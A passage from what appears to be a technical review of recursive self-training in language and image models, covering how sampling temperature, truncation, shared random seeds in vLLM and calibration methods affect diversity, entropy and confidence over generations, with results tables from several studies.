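A single pass helped more than turning off truncation, so Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition. A single pass also halves the number of training steps. Less training may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because the run that went through half the answers twice took the same number of steps and did worse than the single pass.

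With one pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4. This agrees with the zero-gradient argument, but it comes from one seed, and four rounds may be too few to reveal a slow loss from finite samples.

A model's entropy can fall while it keeps useful alternatives. In Zhang and colleagues' coding experiments, one round of self-training with truncated samples raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's success rate on the first attempt from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%. They explain that truncation suppresses wrong tokens where the syntax permits only one continuation, but can leave several approaches available where more than one would work. The result covers a single round, so it does not show how long the benefit would last.

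### What sharpening did to confidence

Sumit and colleagues also gave the models from each round 600 multiple-choice exam questions and measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. They distinguish the overall level of confidence from discrimination, which is whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Dividing the logits by a suitable temperature after training can correct the overall level but generally cannot repair discrimination.

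The original model was right 57.3% of the time but had an average confidence of 96.3%, so almost anything that lowered its confidence would look like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it first, by dividing its logits by about 10.5, and applied the same correction to the later models to see how far their confidence had drifted.

After five rounds of the standard loop, accuracy had barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Overall, confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, went from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference within the noise.

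The damage was concentrated among the answers the model was most sure of. In the most confident fifth, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so the error rate rose by half. Someone who relied only on high-confidence answers would have noticed a decline that didn't show up in the overall accuracy score.

Several changes to training are meant to prevent overconfidence, and Sumit and colleagues compared them in the same loop:

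- Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 0.9.
- Focal loss gives less weight to a token the more confidently the model predicts it.
- An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probabilities.
- Reference mixing replaces half of the model's answers with the answers supplied with the dataset.

The table gives averages over three seeds after five rounds. Drift is average confidence minus accuracy under the original correction, so a negative number means underconfidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last column uses a new correction for each round, which is explained below the table.

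| Training method | Entropy kept per round | Drift | AUROC | Accuracy, most confident fifth | Calibration error, original correction | Calibration error, updated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5% | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | 94.4% | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 83.3% | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% | 0.092 | 0.088 |
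| Entropy bonus | 85.8% | 0.000 | 0.715 | 83.1% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 96.9% | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two untruncated answers per question | 90.2% | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Reference mixing | 131.3% | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Truncated cross-entropy, the entropy bonus and a single pass kept confidence close to its calibrated starting level, but they did not significantly improve AUROC. Focal loss and two answers per question did improve it, but they made the model underconfident. Reference mixing made the model even more underconfident and did not significantly improve AUROC.

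The updated correction doesn't require the correct answers. In each round, Sumit and colleagues choose the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the exam questions matches that of the calibrated original. For every method except label smoothing, the resulting calibration error was within 0.010 of the error from fitting the temperature to the correct answers. Label smoothing trains the model toward softened targets, which probably changes the shape of its predictions as well as their sharpness.

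Most of the change in confidence was therefore a change of scale. Focal loss followed by the updated correction removed most of the underconfidence and kept the better discrimination. Its AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop after the same correction. The updated correction also reduced calibration error from 0.247 to 0.057 on the larger Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on reference answers alone.

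In the single-seed run with one pass and no truncation, the entropy of the generated answers stayed flat, but the model still became underconfident on the exam, with a drift of −0.073, so stable entropy on one task does not guarantee stable confidence on another. In another single-seed experiment, Sumit and colleagues trained only on the half of the answers the model was most confident in. This kept 83.0% of the entropy per round, compared with 88.1% for a random half, and ended with a drift of +0.046 instead of −0.003.

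The comparison of training methods covers one small model and one set of questions. With three seeds, the advantage of focal loss over training on half the answers was too small to rule out chance.

### Random draws that repeat

Sampling software can cause a much faster loss of diversity that looks like model collapse. A program generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, which researchers often fix so that they can repeat an experiment. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that fixing the seed can make a recursive loop converge on a few meaningless phrases.

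Liu and Han studied eight open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia, and a filter selected 2,100 of the resulting texts for training. Every generation started again from the original weights and made one pass through this data. The sampler used T = 1, top-p = 0.95 and penalties on repeated words. To measure diversity, they divided the number of different four-word sequences (4-grams) in 800 continuations by the total number of 4-grams.

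In StableLM-2-1.6B, a Stability AI model, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when every generation used seed 42, but it was still 0.95 when the seed changed each generation. The two runs were otherwise identical.

The cause is how vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, picks tokens. For each token v in the vocabulary, it draws a random number $q_v$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It then chooses the token with the largest $p_v/q_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for v, so a small draw favors a token. Over many independent draws, this method picks each token with probability exactly $p_v$.

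If a user submits a batch of prompts with one seed, however, vLLM gives every prompt the same sequence of draws. The fourteenth token of every continuation, for example, depends on the same set of random numbers. In one batch, the word "in" had an unusually small draw at that position, and StableLM-2-1.6B wrote it there in 262 of 800 continuations, when its usual frequency would give about 5. Each continuation is still a valid sample from the model, but the samples in the batch are not independent.

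Training then strengthens the coincidence. According to Liu and Han, a token with probability p and draw x wins with probability

$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

where the chance comes from the draws of the competing tokens. Take a token with a probability of 5% and a draw of 0.051, small enough that only one draw in twenty is lower. It wins about 38% of the time. If training on the resulting text raises its probability to 10%, the same draw makes it win about 63% of the time in the next generation. The loop continues to reinforce whatever the original draws happened to favor.

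For example, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" in 2 of 800 continuations in generation 0, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800 in later generations.

Both the sharing and the replay are necessary for this rapid loss. If the prompts share draws but the seed changes each generation, the tokens that training has strengthened meet new draws, which favor them only by chance. If each prompt has its own seed and keeps it, the draws return, but they favor different tokens in different texts, so no phrase dominates the training data. Liu and Han tested all four combinations:

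| Same draws for every prompt | Same draws in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B, generation 3 | StableLM-3B, generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Replaying a shared seed reduced the share of distinct 4-grams to between 0.045 and 0.38 in seven of the eight models, while separate seeds kept it at 0.98 or higher. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost little diversity either way.

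Changing a shared seed each generation slows the process but does not eliminate the risk. By generation 8, one phrase had spread to 15% of StableLM-3B's continuations and another to 30% of Minitron-4B's. Using a separate seed for every prompt avoids the problem and still allows an exact record of the settings.

The damage also gets into the weights, so changing the seed afterward does not fully restore the model. Liu and Han took the generation-3 model from the worst StableLM-2-1.6B run and sampled it again with a separate seed for each prompt. The share of distinct 4-grams recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every continuation still appeared in 46% of the new ones.

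### Lower temperature and earlier reports of collapse

Replaying the seed made almost no difference at T = 0.7. Liu and Han ran both StableLM models for six generations, and each model's final share of distinct 4-grams differed by at most 0.02 between replayed and separate seeds. They suggest that at a lower temperature, fewer tokens have moderate probabilities across many unrelated contexts, so a single small draw can no longer put the same word into much of the batch.

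A slower loss remained with separate seeds. At T = 0.7, StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.991 to 0.916 in six generations, while at T = 1 it stayed at 0.999 through generation 5. This difference is consistent with temperature having an effect of its own. The loss at T = 0.7 is modest, given that perfect learning would have lowered the effective temperature to 0.12. Each generation restarted from the original weights and trained only briefly, and the repetition penalties may also have limited the loss.

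The seed effect may explain why some experiments report repeated phrases within a few generations, even though theory predicts a gradual loss from sampling errors. Liu and Han found the risky pattern in the code for *Collapse or Thrive*, a 2025 paper by Kazdan and colleagues. That code sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time and requested 64 texts for each, all under one seed. When Liu and Han ran the same kind of request with a small substitute model, only 64 of the 4,096 texts it returned were different. In one set of the paper's published data from Google's Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times.

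This does not show that the paper's conclusions are wrong, since Liu and Han did not repeat its experiments with separate seeds. They also did not check which other reports of fast collapse used replayed seeds. Some cannot have had this problem. The language experiment of Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which makes no random draws. The standard generation function in the Hugging Face library draws separately for each text in a batch, so it does not share draws between them. Fast losses at low temperature also need another explanation, at least if other models behave like the two StableLM models at T = 0.7.

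Even with separate seeds, Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B became increasingly incoherent within three generations, while the other five models changed slowly. By the third generation, 93% of Granite's continuations contained a long run of symbols. Their share of distinct 4-grams was still close to 1 because the nonsense differed from text to text.

Outputs can converge even without retraining. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had commercial models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added those articles to the pages for the next round, all at T = 1. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model came to give essentially the same answer every time, which did not happen in control runs without the model-written articles. The weights never changed, so the convergence came entirely from the pages the model was given.

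## Experiments that compare decoding settings in the loop

To isolate the effect of temperature, an experiment has to change only the decoder between runs of the loop. Drayson and colleagues compared six decoders this way on two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They trained generation 0 on WikiText-2, which contains about two million tokens from Wikipedia articles. Each of the next nine generations started again from the original pretrained weights and trained for one pass on the previous generation's output.

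### What the diversity score measures

The diversity score counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For each text it takes the share of two-, three- and four-item runs that are distinct, and multiplies the three shares:

$$D = 100 \times \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total } n\text{-grams}}$$

A text with 90% distinct pairs, 98% distinct triples and 99% distinct runs of four scores 87. The formula printed in the paper uses one minus each share, which can't have produced the reported scores. It would give a text stuck in a loop nearly 100 and human text nearly 0, but the paper reports 88.8 for human text and 1.0 for GPT-2's greedy output.

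Since this score only measures repetition within a text, Drayson and colleagues also used Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others. Lower Self-BLEU means more variety. MAUVE compares a sample of machine text with a sample of human text, and 100 is the best score.

The table gives diversity and MAUVE at generations 0 and 9, and perplexity on human test text at generation 9. Perplexity started at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2.

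| Decoder | GPT-2: diversity | Perplexity | MAUVE | SmolLM2: diversity | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untruncated sampling | 94.9 → 99.8 | 58.6 | 90.2 → 7.2 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 14.8 | 91.3 → 83.8 |
| T = 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 44.6 | 94.2 → 22.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 23.7 | 91.5 → 21.7 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 49.0 | 91.0 → 57.4 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 21.8 | 94.4 → 67.4 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 48.4 | 95.2 → 70.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 19.0 | 95.5 → 68.4 |
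| Beam search, 5 beams | 16.8 → 10.9 | 78.1 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 88.9 | 3.9 → 1.1 |
| Greedy | 1.0 → 0.7 | 82.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 90.2 | 4.3 → 1.1 |

### The loss at T = 0.9

At T = 0.9, both models lost about 70% of their diversity score. If the three shares in the formula were equal, GPT-2's drop would mean repeated n-grams rose from about 4% of the text to 37%. Texts also became more similar to one another, with Self-BLEU rising from 33 to 55 for GPT-2 and from 46 to 62 for SmolLM2.

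Top-k and top-p reduce diversity less than low temperature does, even though they remove tokens outright. For top-k, this fits the theory, in which a fixed cutoff has its full effect in the first round, while the effect of temperature compounds with each round.

Two other explanations for the loss are unlikely. The T = 0.9 runs might have included a default top-k cutoff of 50 tokens, but that combination should produce less varied text than the cutoff alone, yet the T = 0.9 texts scored slightly higher than the top-k texts at generation 0. Replayed random draws are also unlikely, because Liu and Han found them most harmful at T = 1, where Drayson and colleagues saw no loss of diversity.

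Ranking the decoders by perplexity would have given a different order. GPT-2's best final perplexity came from the T = 0.9 loop, which produced the most repetitive text of any random decoder. For SmolLM2, T = 0.9 had a similar effect on variety but gave the worst perplexity of the four random decoders.

Token accuracy, the share of test tokens that the model ranks first, helps explain this. Pure tempering never changes the order of the tokens, so it would raise perplexity by making the model overconfident, without changing accuracy. In SmolLM2's greedy loop, perplexity rose almost sevenfold while accuracy only fell from 47.9% to 44.0%. GPT-2's accuracy fell most under untruncated sampling, from 38.7% to 32.5%, which points to accumulated errors more than to sharpening.

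These results don't show how closely the loop followed the $T^g$ rule. If each generation learned perfectly, text sampled from generation 9 at T = 0.9 would match text sampled from generation 0 at T = 0.35. Drayson and colleagues did not sample generation 0 at that temperature, and a repetition score can't be converted into an effective temperature without such a comparison.

### How untruncated GPT-2 stayed varied but stopped resembling human text

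Untruncated sampling raised GPT-2's diversity score to 99.8, well above the 88.8 for human text. A string of random words would score about as high, because it hardly ever repeats a phrase. The other measures suggest that GPT-2's output was becoming more like random text. Its Self-BLEU dropped to 6.8, against 42.9 for human text, so its articles shared far fewer phrases than real articles do. Its readability score fell from 40.6 to −10.1, while human text scored 50.3.

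The probable cause is the unreliable tail of low-probability tokens that Holtzman and colleagues described. Untruncated sampling puts some unsuitable tokens from this tail into the training text, and the next model learns them as ordinary usage and adds its own. Lower temperatures and truncation keep many of these mistakes out of the training text.

Drayson and colleagues saw both processes when they used the generation-0 model to score text from later generations. Human text made up about a third of each training set in these runs. Under top-k sampling, the later texts had lower and more tightly clustered perplexities, so they had become more predictable. Under untruncated sampling, perplexities rose and spread out.

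SmolLM2 changed much less at T = 1. Its perplexity rose from 13.4 to 14.8, and its diversity stayed close to that of human text. A stronger model probably has fewer errors in its tail, so sampling at T = 1 does less damage. This is a guess, because the comparison covers only two models, which also differ in their training data and vocabularies.

The outputs of image generators can also spread out when errors dominate. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) trained a diffusion model on a mixture of bell curves in ten dimensions. Diffusion models make samples by gradually removing noise. The samples dispersed over 20 generations when only 10% of each training set was fresh real data, but stayed in place when 90% was.

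Real text also limited the losses in the language models. In one of Drayson and colleagues' mixed runs, about a third of each later training set was human text, another third came from the latest model generation, and the rest came from earlier ones. SmolLM2's diversity at T = 0.9 fell from 83.3 to 71.2, whereas it fell to 24.4 in the fully synthetic loop. GPT-2's MAUVE score under untruncated sampling ended at 76.0 instead of 7.2.

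### Words, sentence structure and meaning

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured three kinds of narrowing in a chain of six models. They fine-tuned the first model on human text and each later one on its predecessor's output, always starting from a fresh copy of Meta's OPT-350M. They ran the chain for three tasks: summarizing news articles, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories from short prompts.

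For vocabulary, the table uses distinct-3, the number of different three-word sequences in a fixed-length sample divided by the total number of three-word sequences. For syntax, Guo and colleagues turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and measured the average distance between trees. For meaning, they represented each sentence as a vector, with sentences of similar content close together, and measured the average distance between vectors. Each cell gives the values for human text, the first model and the sixth model.

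| Task | Decoder | Distinct-3 | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | T = 0.3, p = 0.1 | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | T = 0.5, p = 0.5 | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | T = 0.7, p = 0.9 | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Phrase variety fell in every task, while variety of meaning barely changed. Syntactic variety roughly halved between the first and sixth models for news and stories, but rose and then fell for abstracts. Guo and colleagues add that the sentences connected less and less well with one another, so stable variety of meaning does not imply that the texts were still good.

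A common habit can spread. For example, many abstracts in computational linguistics end with a link to the code or data. Later models in the chain added such links repeatedly, sometimes four or five in one abstract, along with remarks about licenses and leaderboards.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in the most creative task, story writing, but their results support this for syntax and not for phrases. Between the first and sixth models, distinct-3 fell by 39% for abstracts, 28% for news and 13% for stories. Most of the loss in stories had already happened in the first model, before any recursive training.

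The decoding settings also changed with the task. Stories had the highest temperature and the loosest truncation. News summaries used settings close to greedy decoding, since at p = 0.1 the sampler keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 10%. The faster loss of phrases in news and abstracts could therefore come from the colder settings, the tasks themselves or both.

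Two variations on the story task came closer to ordinary data collection. In one, a filter discarded the 20% of stories that scored worst for grammatical acceptability, and diversity fell considerably faster. In the other, Guo and colleagues added unseen human stories in every round, so that they made up about a fifth of each training set. This slowed the decline only a little.

### The same trade-off in image generators

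Researchers tested biased sampling in image loops before anyone compared decoders for text. The sampling bias λ that Alemohammad and colleagues introduced takes a different form in each type of image generator:

- In StyleGAN2, which generates images of faces, it is the strength of a setting that pulls samples toward the average face.
- In their diffusion model for handwritten digits, it equals 1/(1 + w), where w is the guidance weight, a setting that makes the images more typical of the requested digit.

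For a bell curve, where λ is equivalent to temperature, each refit starts from a variance that λ has already reduced, so after g generations the expected variance is $\lambda^g$ times the original, as in the formula for temperature.

Alemohammad and colleagues compared unbiased sampling (λ = 1) with biased sampling (λ = 0.7 for faces and λ = 0.5 for digits). Within five generations, biased sampling had raised precision but lowered recall. An overall measure of the distance between generated and real images increased under both kinds of sampling.

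The difference is clearest in the digits. At λ = 1, the clusters for the ten digits drifted and merged, and the digits were illegible by generation 10. At λ = 0.8, they were still legible, but the samples of each digit had converged toward a single version. The language models failed in similar ways. SmolLM2 became repetitive at T = 0.9, and GPT-2 became incoherent at T = 1.

Sampling bias also affected how much synthetic data was useful. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated a loop in which each generation fitted a bell curve to a mix of new real samples and synthetic ones. A moderate number of synthetic samples improved the final fit, but too many made it worse than training on the real samples alone. With stronger bias, fewer synthetic samples were enough to make the fit worse. With nearly unbiased sampling, additional synthetic data always seemed to help, though Alemohammad and colleagues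 leave open whether this is true beyond bell curves.

### When temperature seems to make little difference

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, mainly study groups of models, but they also tested different temperatures on a single OPT-125M over ten rounds. They compared a beam search baseline with sampling from the 50 most likely tokens at T = 0.5, 1 and 2. T = 0.5 barely changed perplexity on human text, and T = 1 lowered it slightly. At T = 2, perplexity rose sharply in the early rounds and then fell relative to the baseline.

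Drayson and colleagues saw much larger effects. GPT-2's final perplexity was 83 with greedy decoding and 45 at T = 0.9. The two loops differ in model, training length and starting weights, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Hodel and West measured only perplexity, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of temperature on variety. GPT-2's loop at T = 0.9 had the best perplexity but still became highly repetitive.

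The effect of temperature also depends on whether it is applied during training or sampling. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) trained 30 text generators that differed only in training temperature. Each learned by trying to fool a second network that judged whether a text was real. The generators trained at higher temperatures produced less diverse text when sampled normally afterward, although earlier work had suggested raising the training temperature to increase diversity.

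The generators had adapted to the temperature. Suppose a network has to produce a distribution p while the training program divides its logits by T. It can do this only by learning logits that are T times as large, up to a constant:

$$z_i = T \log p_i$$

Sampling the model afterward without dividing its logits by T gives probabilities proportional to $p_i^T$, an effective temperature of 1/T. With T = 2, the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0.658, 0.237, 0.105), the same as sampling the original at temperature 0.5.

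In recursive training the effect is reversed, because the temperature changes the training text rather than the logits used to train the new model. Sampling that text at a higher temperature makes the new model's output more diverse, and a lower temperature makes it less diverse. Raising "the training temperature" can therefore increase or reduce diversity, depending on whether the phrase refers to sampling the training text or to scaling the logits during training.

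Caccia and colleagues also recommend comparing text generators across a range of sampling temperatures, since two models may differ only in how sharp their default distributions are. The same test could be applied to later generations in a recursive loop. If warmer sampling restored a later model's variety without making its text worse than generation 0's, its distribution would only have become sharper. If warmer sampling produced nonsense, the model would have lost real alternatives. Drayson and colleagues sampled each loop at a single setting, so their results don't show which of these happened.

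### Larger models

No published experiment appears to vary temperature over several generations in a model with more than 10 billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from larger models trained for one round, and from repeated loops in which researchers varied something other than temperature.

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest temperature comparison, using Qwen3-30B-Instruct for a single round. Without truncation, the model solved the most problems when the product of the training and sampling temperatures was about 1.2, so low-temperature training text was not the best choice even for code. Changing the sampling temperature without retraining only moved the success rate between 41.3% and 43.5%.

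In their four Qwen models, the chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts rose more than the chance of solving it on the first, which they take as evidence that self-training preserved diversity. The other two models showed the opposite pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, first-attempt success rose by 5.3 points and five-attempt success by only 1.9. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 3.5 and 1.0 points. GPT-OSS-20B had little room to improve, since it already solved 86% of the problems within five attempts, but that doesn't explain the result for Llama, which solved 23%.

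*CoT-Factory* (2026) reports a similar benefit from synthetic data sampled at higher temperatures. One model wrote the missing reasoning for records of AI agents at work, and a student model trained on the result. Nearly all the reasoning passed quality control from T = 0.3 upward, yet raising the temperature further improved the student's benchmark score by up to another 6.67 points. The paper's explanation is that sampling at lower temperatures produces only a few of the valid ways to reason through a task.

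Nakamura and colleagues (2026) further pretrained the open OLMo 2 models for several rounds on text the models had written themselves, varying the prompts and data filters. Plain self-training improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks, regardless of model size. The result doesn't show whether larger models would lose diversity at the same rate as smaller ones.

Repeated training also failed to help code-writing models in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), which mainly used the 1.1-billion-parameter SantaCoder. Each training round used 5,000 programs selected from the model's output. The study compared different ways of checking the programs, including no check at all, and performance ended below its starting level in every case. Like Nakamura and colleagues, Song, Cai and Zhao did not test the effect of changing the decoder.

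### How the designs differ

The language-model experiments that changed the decoder or tracked diversity used quite different loops:

| Study | Models | Rounds of retraining | Weights at the start of each round | Decoding settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drayson and colleagues | GPT-2 117M, SmolLM2 360M | 9 | Original | Six decoders |
| Guo and colleagues | OPT-350M | 5 | Original | One combination per task |
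| Hodel and West | OPT-125M | 10 | From the previous round | Beam search, T = 0.5, 1 and 2 |
| Liu and Han | StableLM 1.6B and 3B | Up to 6 | Original | T = 0.7 and 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1 | Original | T from 0.5 to 2 |

Diversity collapsed at T = 0.9 even though restoring the original weights should slow the loss, so Drayson and colleagues' numbers may understate what happens when a developer keeps training the same model. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a comparison that could settle the question. One loop restarts from the base model and the other carries its weights forward, with the same amount of training data in both. Running both loops at several temperatures would show whether changes in the weights add to the effect of training on text sampled at low temperature.

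Most loops are also short. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) tracked diversity over 50 generations by counting the edits needed to turn one output into another. Some loops still had diversity at the end, although the researchers expected it to reach zero eventually. A larger share of generated data sped up the decline, and fresh data slowed it but didn't stop it. A setting that looks safe after five or ten generations could therefore still be losing diversity.

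Few of these studies repeat their runs. Drayson and colleagues report one result for each combination of model and decoder. Chance is unlikely to explain a loss of about 60 points that appears in both models, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. For example, whether top-k or top-p preserves more variety depends on the model. Shumailov and colleagues ran five random seeds for ten generations, as *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) notes, but they used beam search throughout. Computing time is one obstacle to repeating runs. Guo and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours for a single six-model chain on the story task, with a model of only 350 million parameters.

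## Measuring diversity when richness and evenness move apart

A recursive loop can lose words (lower richness) while using the remaining words more evenly (higher evenness). One measure of entropy can then fall while another does not, so two researchers who apply different measures to the same text may disagree about whether the loop is narrowing at all.

### A family of entropies

The Rényi entropies differ in how much weight they give to common items. For probabilities $p_i$ and a chosen order α,

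$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}$$

The formula breaks down at α = 1 and at infinity, where limits take its place. Four orders cover most uses:

- Order 0 is the logarithm of the number of different words, so it measures richness alone.
- Order 1 is Shannon entropy.
- Order 2, collision entropy, is $-\log_2$ of the chance that two random draws from the text give the same word.
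- Order infinity, min-entropy, depends only on the commonest word. It is $-\log_2$ of that word's share.

One 20-word text might use "the" eight times and twelve other words once each. Another 20-word text might use two words four times each and six words twice each.

| Measure | First text | Second text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 13 | 8 | −5 |
| Order 0 (bits) | 3.70 | 3.00 | −0.70 |
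| Order 1 | 3.12 | 2.92 | −0.20 |
| Order 2 | 2.40 | 2.84 | +0.44 |
| Order infinity | 1.32 | 2.32 | +1.00 |

The second text has a smaller vocabulary, but its most common word makes up 20% of the text instead of 40%. Entropy at low orders mostly reflects the missing words, while entropy at high orders mostly reflects the top word's smaller share. Ecologists have long had the same problem with rare and abundant species, and many report a profile over several orders. They often quote $2^{H_\alpha}$, the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. At order 2, the equivalent number of equally common words is 5.3 for the first text and 7.1 for the second.

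### Variety per token and across a corpus

The word "entropy" is ambiguous in another way. It can describe the model's uncertainty about the next token in one context, or the spread of word frequencies across everything the model writes. If a model predicts a different word with certainty in each of ten contexts, its entropy is zero in the first sense but as high as it can be for ten words in the second.

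Srivastava relates the two quantities through the collision probability C:

$$C(\bar p) = \bar C - V$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average collision probability within a context, $\bar p$ is the average of all the next-token distributions, and V measures how much the predictions vary between contexts. In the example, $\bar C$ is 1, V is 0.9 and $C(\bar p)$ is 0.1.

Real models behave somewhat like this at low temperatures. Srivastava measured Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at 200 points in classic books. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised $\bar C$ from 0.27 to 0.90, which corresponds to a drop from 1.91 to 0.14 bits per token. But V rose from 0.26 to 0.88, so the collision entropy of the average distribution fell only from 6.63 to 5.65 bits. The $T^g$ formula describes each context separately, so it does not by itself determine how far, or even whether, the variety of a whole corpus will fall.

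### GPT-2 at eleven training temperatures

The most detailed measurements come from Srivastava's main experiment, which fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations, starting each generation from the previous one's weights. Every continuation started from 16 tokens of human text. The sampling temperature for the training text varied between runs, with five random seeds at each of eleven temperatures. All the finished models generated the text to be measured with the same sampler (T = 1, top-p = 0.95), so differences in the results come from the models, not the sampler.

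The table shows how word entropy changed from generation 0 to generation 9 at six of the temperatures, without truncation of the training text. The last column gives perplexity, relative to generation 0, on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, a novel the models did not train on.

| Training T | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity | Word types | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −4.35 | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | −95% | 11.6× |
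| 0.90 | −2.91 | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | −87% | 7.8× |
| 1.00 | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | −43% | 3.8× |
| 1.10 | +0.88 | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | +85% | 8.1× |
| 1.25 | +1.44 | +4.36 | +6.62 | +6.66 | +172% | 45.0× |
| 1.50 | +1.80 | +4.87 | +7.25 | +7.37 | +248% | 109.8× |

All four entropies fall at T = 0.7 and rise at T = 1.25, but they switch from falling to rising at different temperatures. Interpolating between the tested temperatures puts the switch at 0.927 for order infinity, 0.962 for order 2, 0.997 for order 1 and 1.035 for order 0. Between 0.927 and 1.035, a range that includes ordinary untruncated sampling at T = 1, a recursive training loop loses vocabulary while its most common word becomes less dominant.

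With perfect learning and unlimited data, every order above 0 would change sign at exactly T = 1, and order 0 would never change. Finite samples and imperfect training must account for the difference. To imitate both without a neural network, Srivastava repeatedly tempered a list of word frequencies, drew 13,000 words from it, and mixed the new frequencies with a small uniform component. Richness again turned upward last, at T = 1.129, and orders 2 and infinity turned upward first, both near T = 0.99. The simulation did not reproduce GPT-2's crossing temperatures, and no theory yet predicts them.

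### Which words changed

The rise in collision entropy at T = 1 came entirely from the most common words. "The" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of the text. The ten most common words of generation 0, all function words such as "to" and "of", accounted for 104% of the fall in collision probability, so the rest of the vocabulary became slightly more concentrated. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from both texts, all four entropies fell. A text with far fewer uses of "the" may just be less grammatical, and word counts don't measure grammar.

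The next-token predictions similarly became flatter but lost much of their far tail. On human text at T = 1, the total probability of tokens outside the 50 most likely grew from 23% to 29%, while the number of tokens with a probability above one in a million fell by 46%.

The measured change in richness also depends on the length of the text. The 43% loss of word types comes from samples of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words. In the first 13,000 words, the loss is 24%, while collision entropy rises by 0.91 bits. In the first 1,000 words or fewer, generation 9 uses more distinct words than generation 0 in every seed. A short passage contains few rare words, so its richness depends mainly on how often the common ones repeat.

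This probably explains a result in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026). Liu trained five models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on their own output for eleven generations. The ratio of different words to total words rose, and hedges, dashes and connecting phrases became more common, while questions, passives, subjunctives and parentheses became much rarer. In the GPT-2 runs at T = 1, Srivastava found that the same ratio, measured over 100 words at a time, rose from 0.75 to 0.84 even as the total vocabulary shrank by 43%.

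### Higher entropy can come with worse text

GPT-2's fit to human text worsens at all six temperatures in the table. The damage is smallest at T = 1, but perplexity still nearly quadruples. Higher temperatures restore entropy at every order, but perplexity at T = 1.25 is 45 times its starting value, which means much of the added variety does not occur in human writing. A developer who raised the temperature until an entropy score recovered could make the model much worse.

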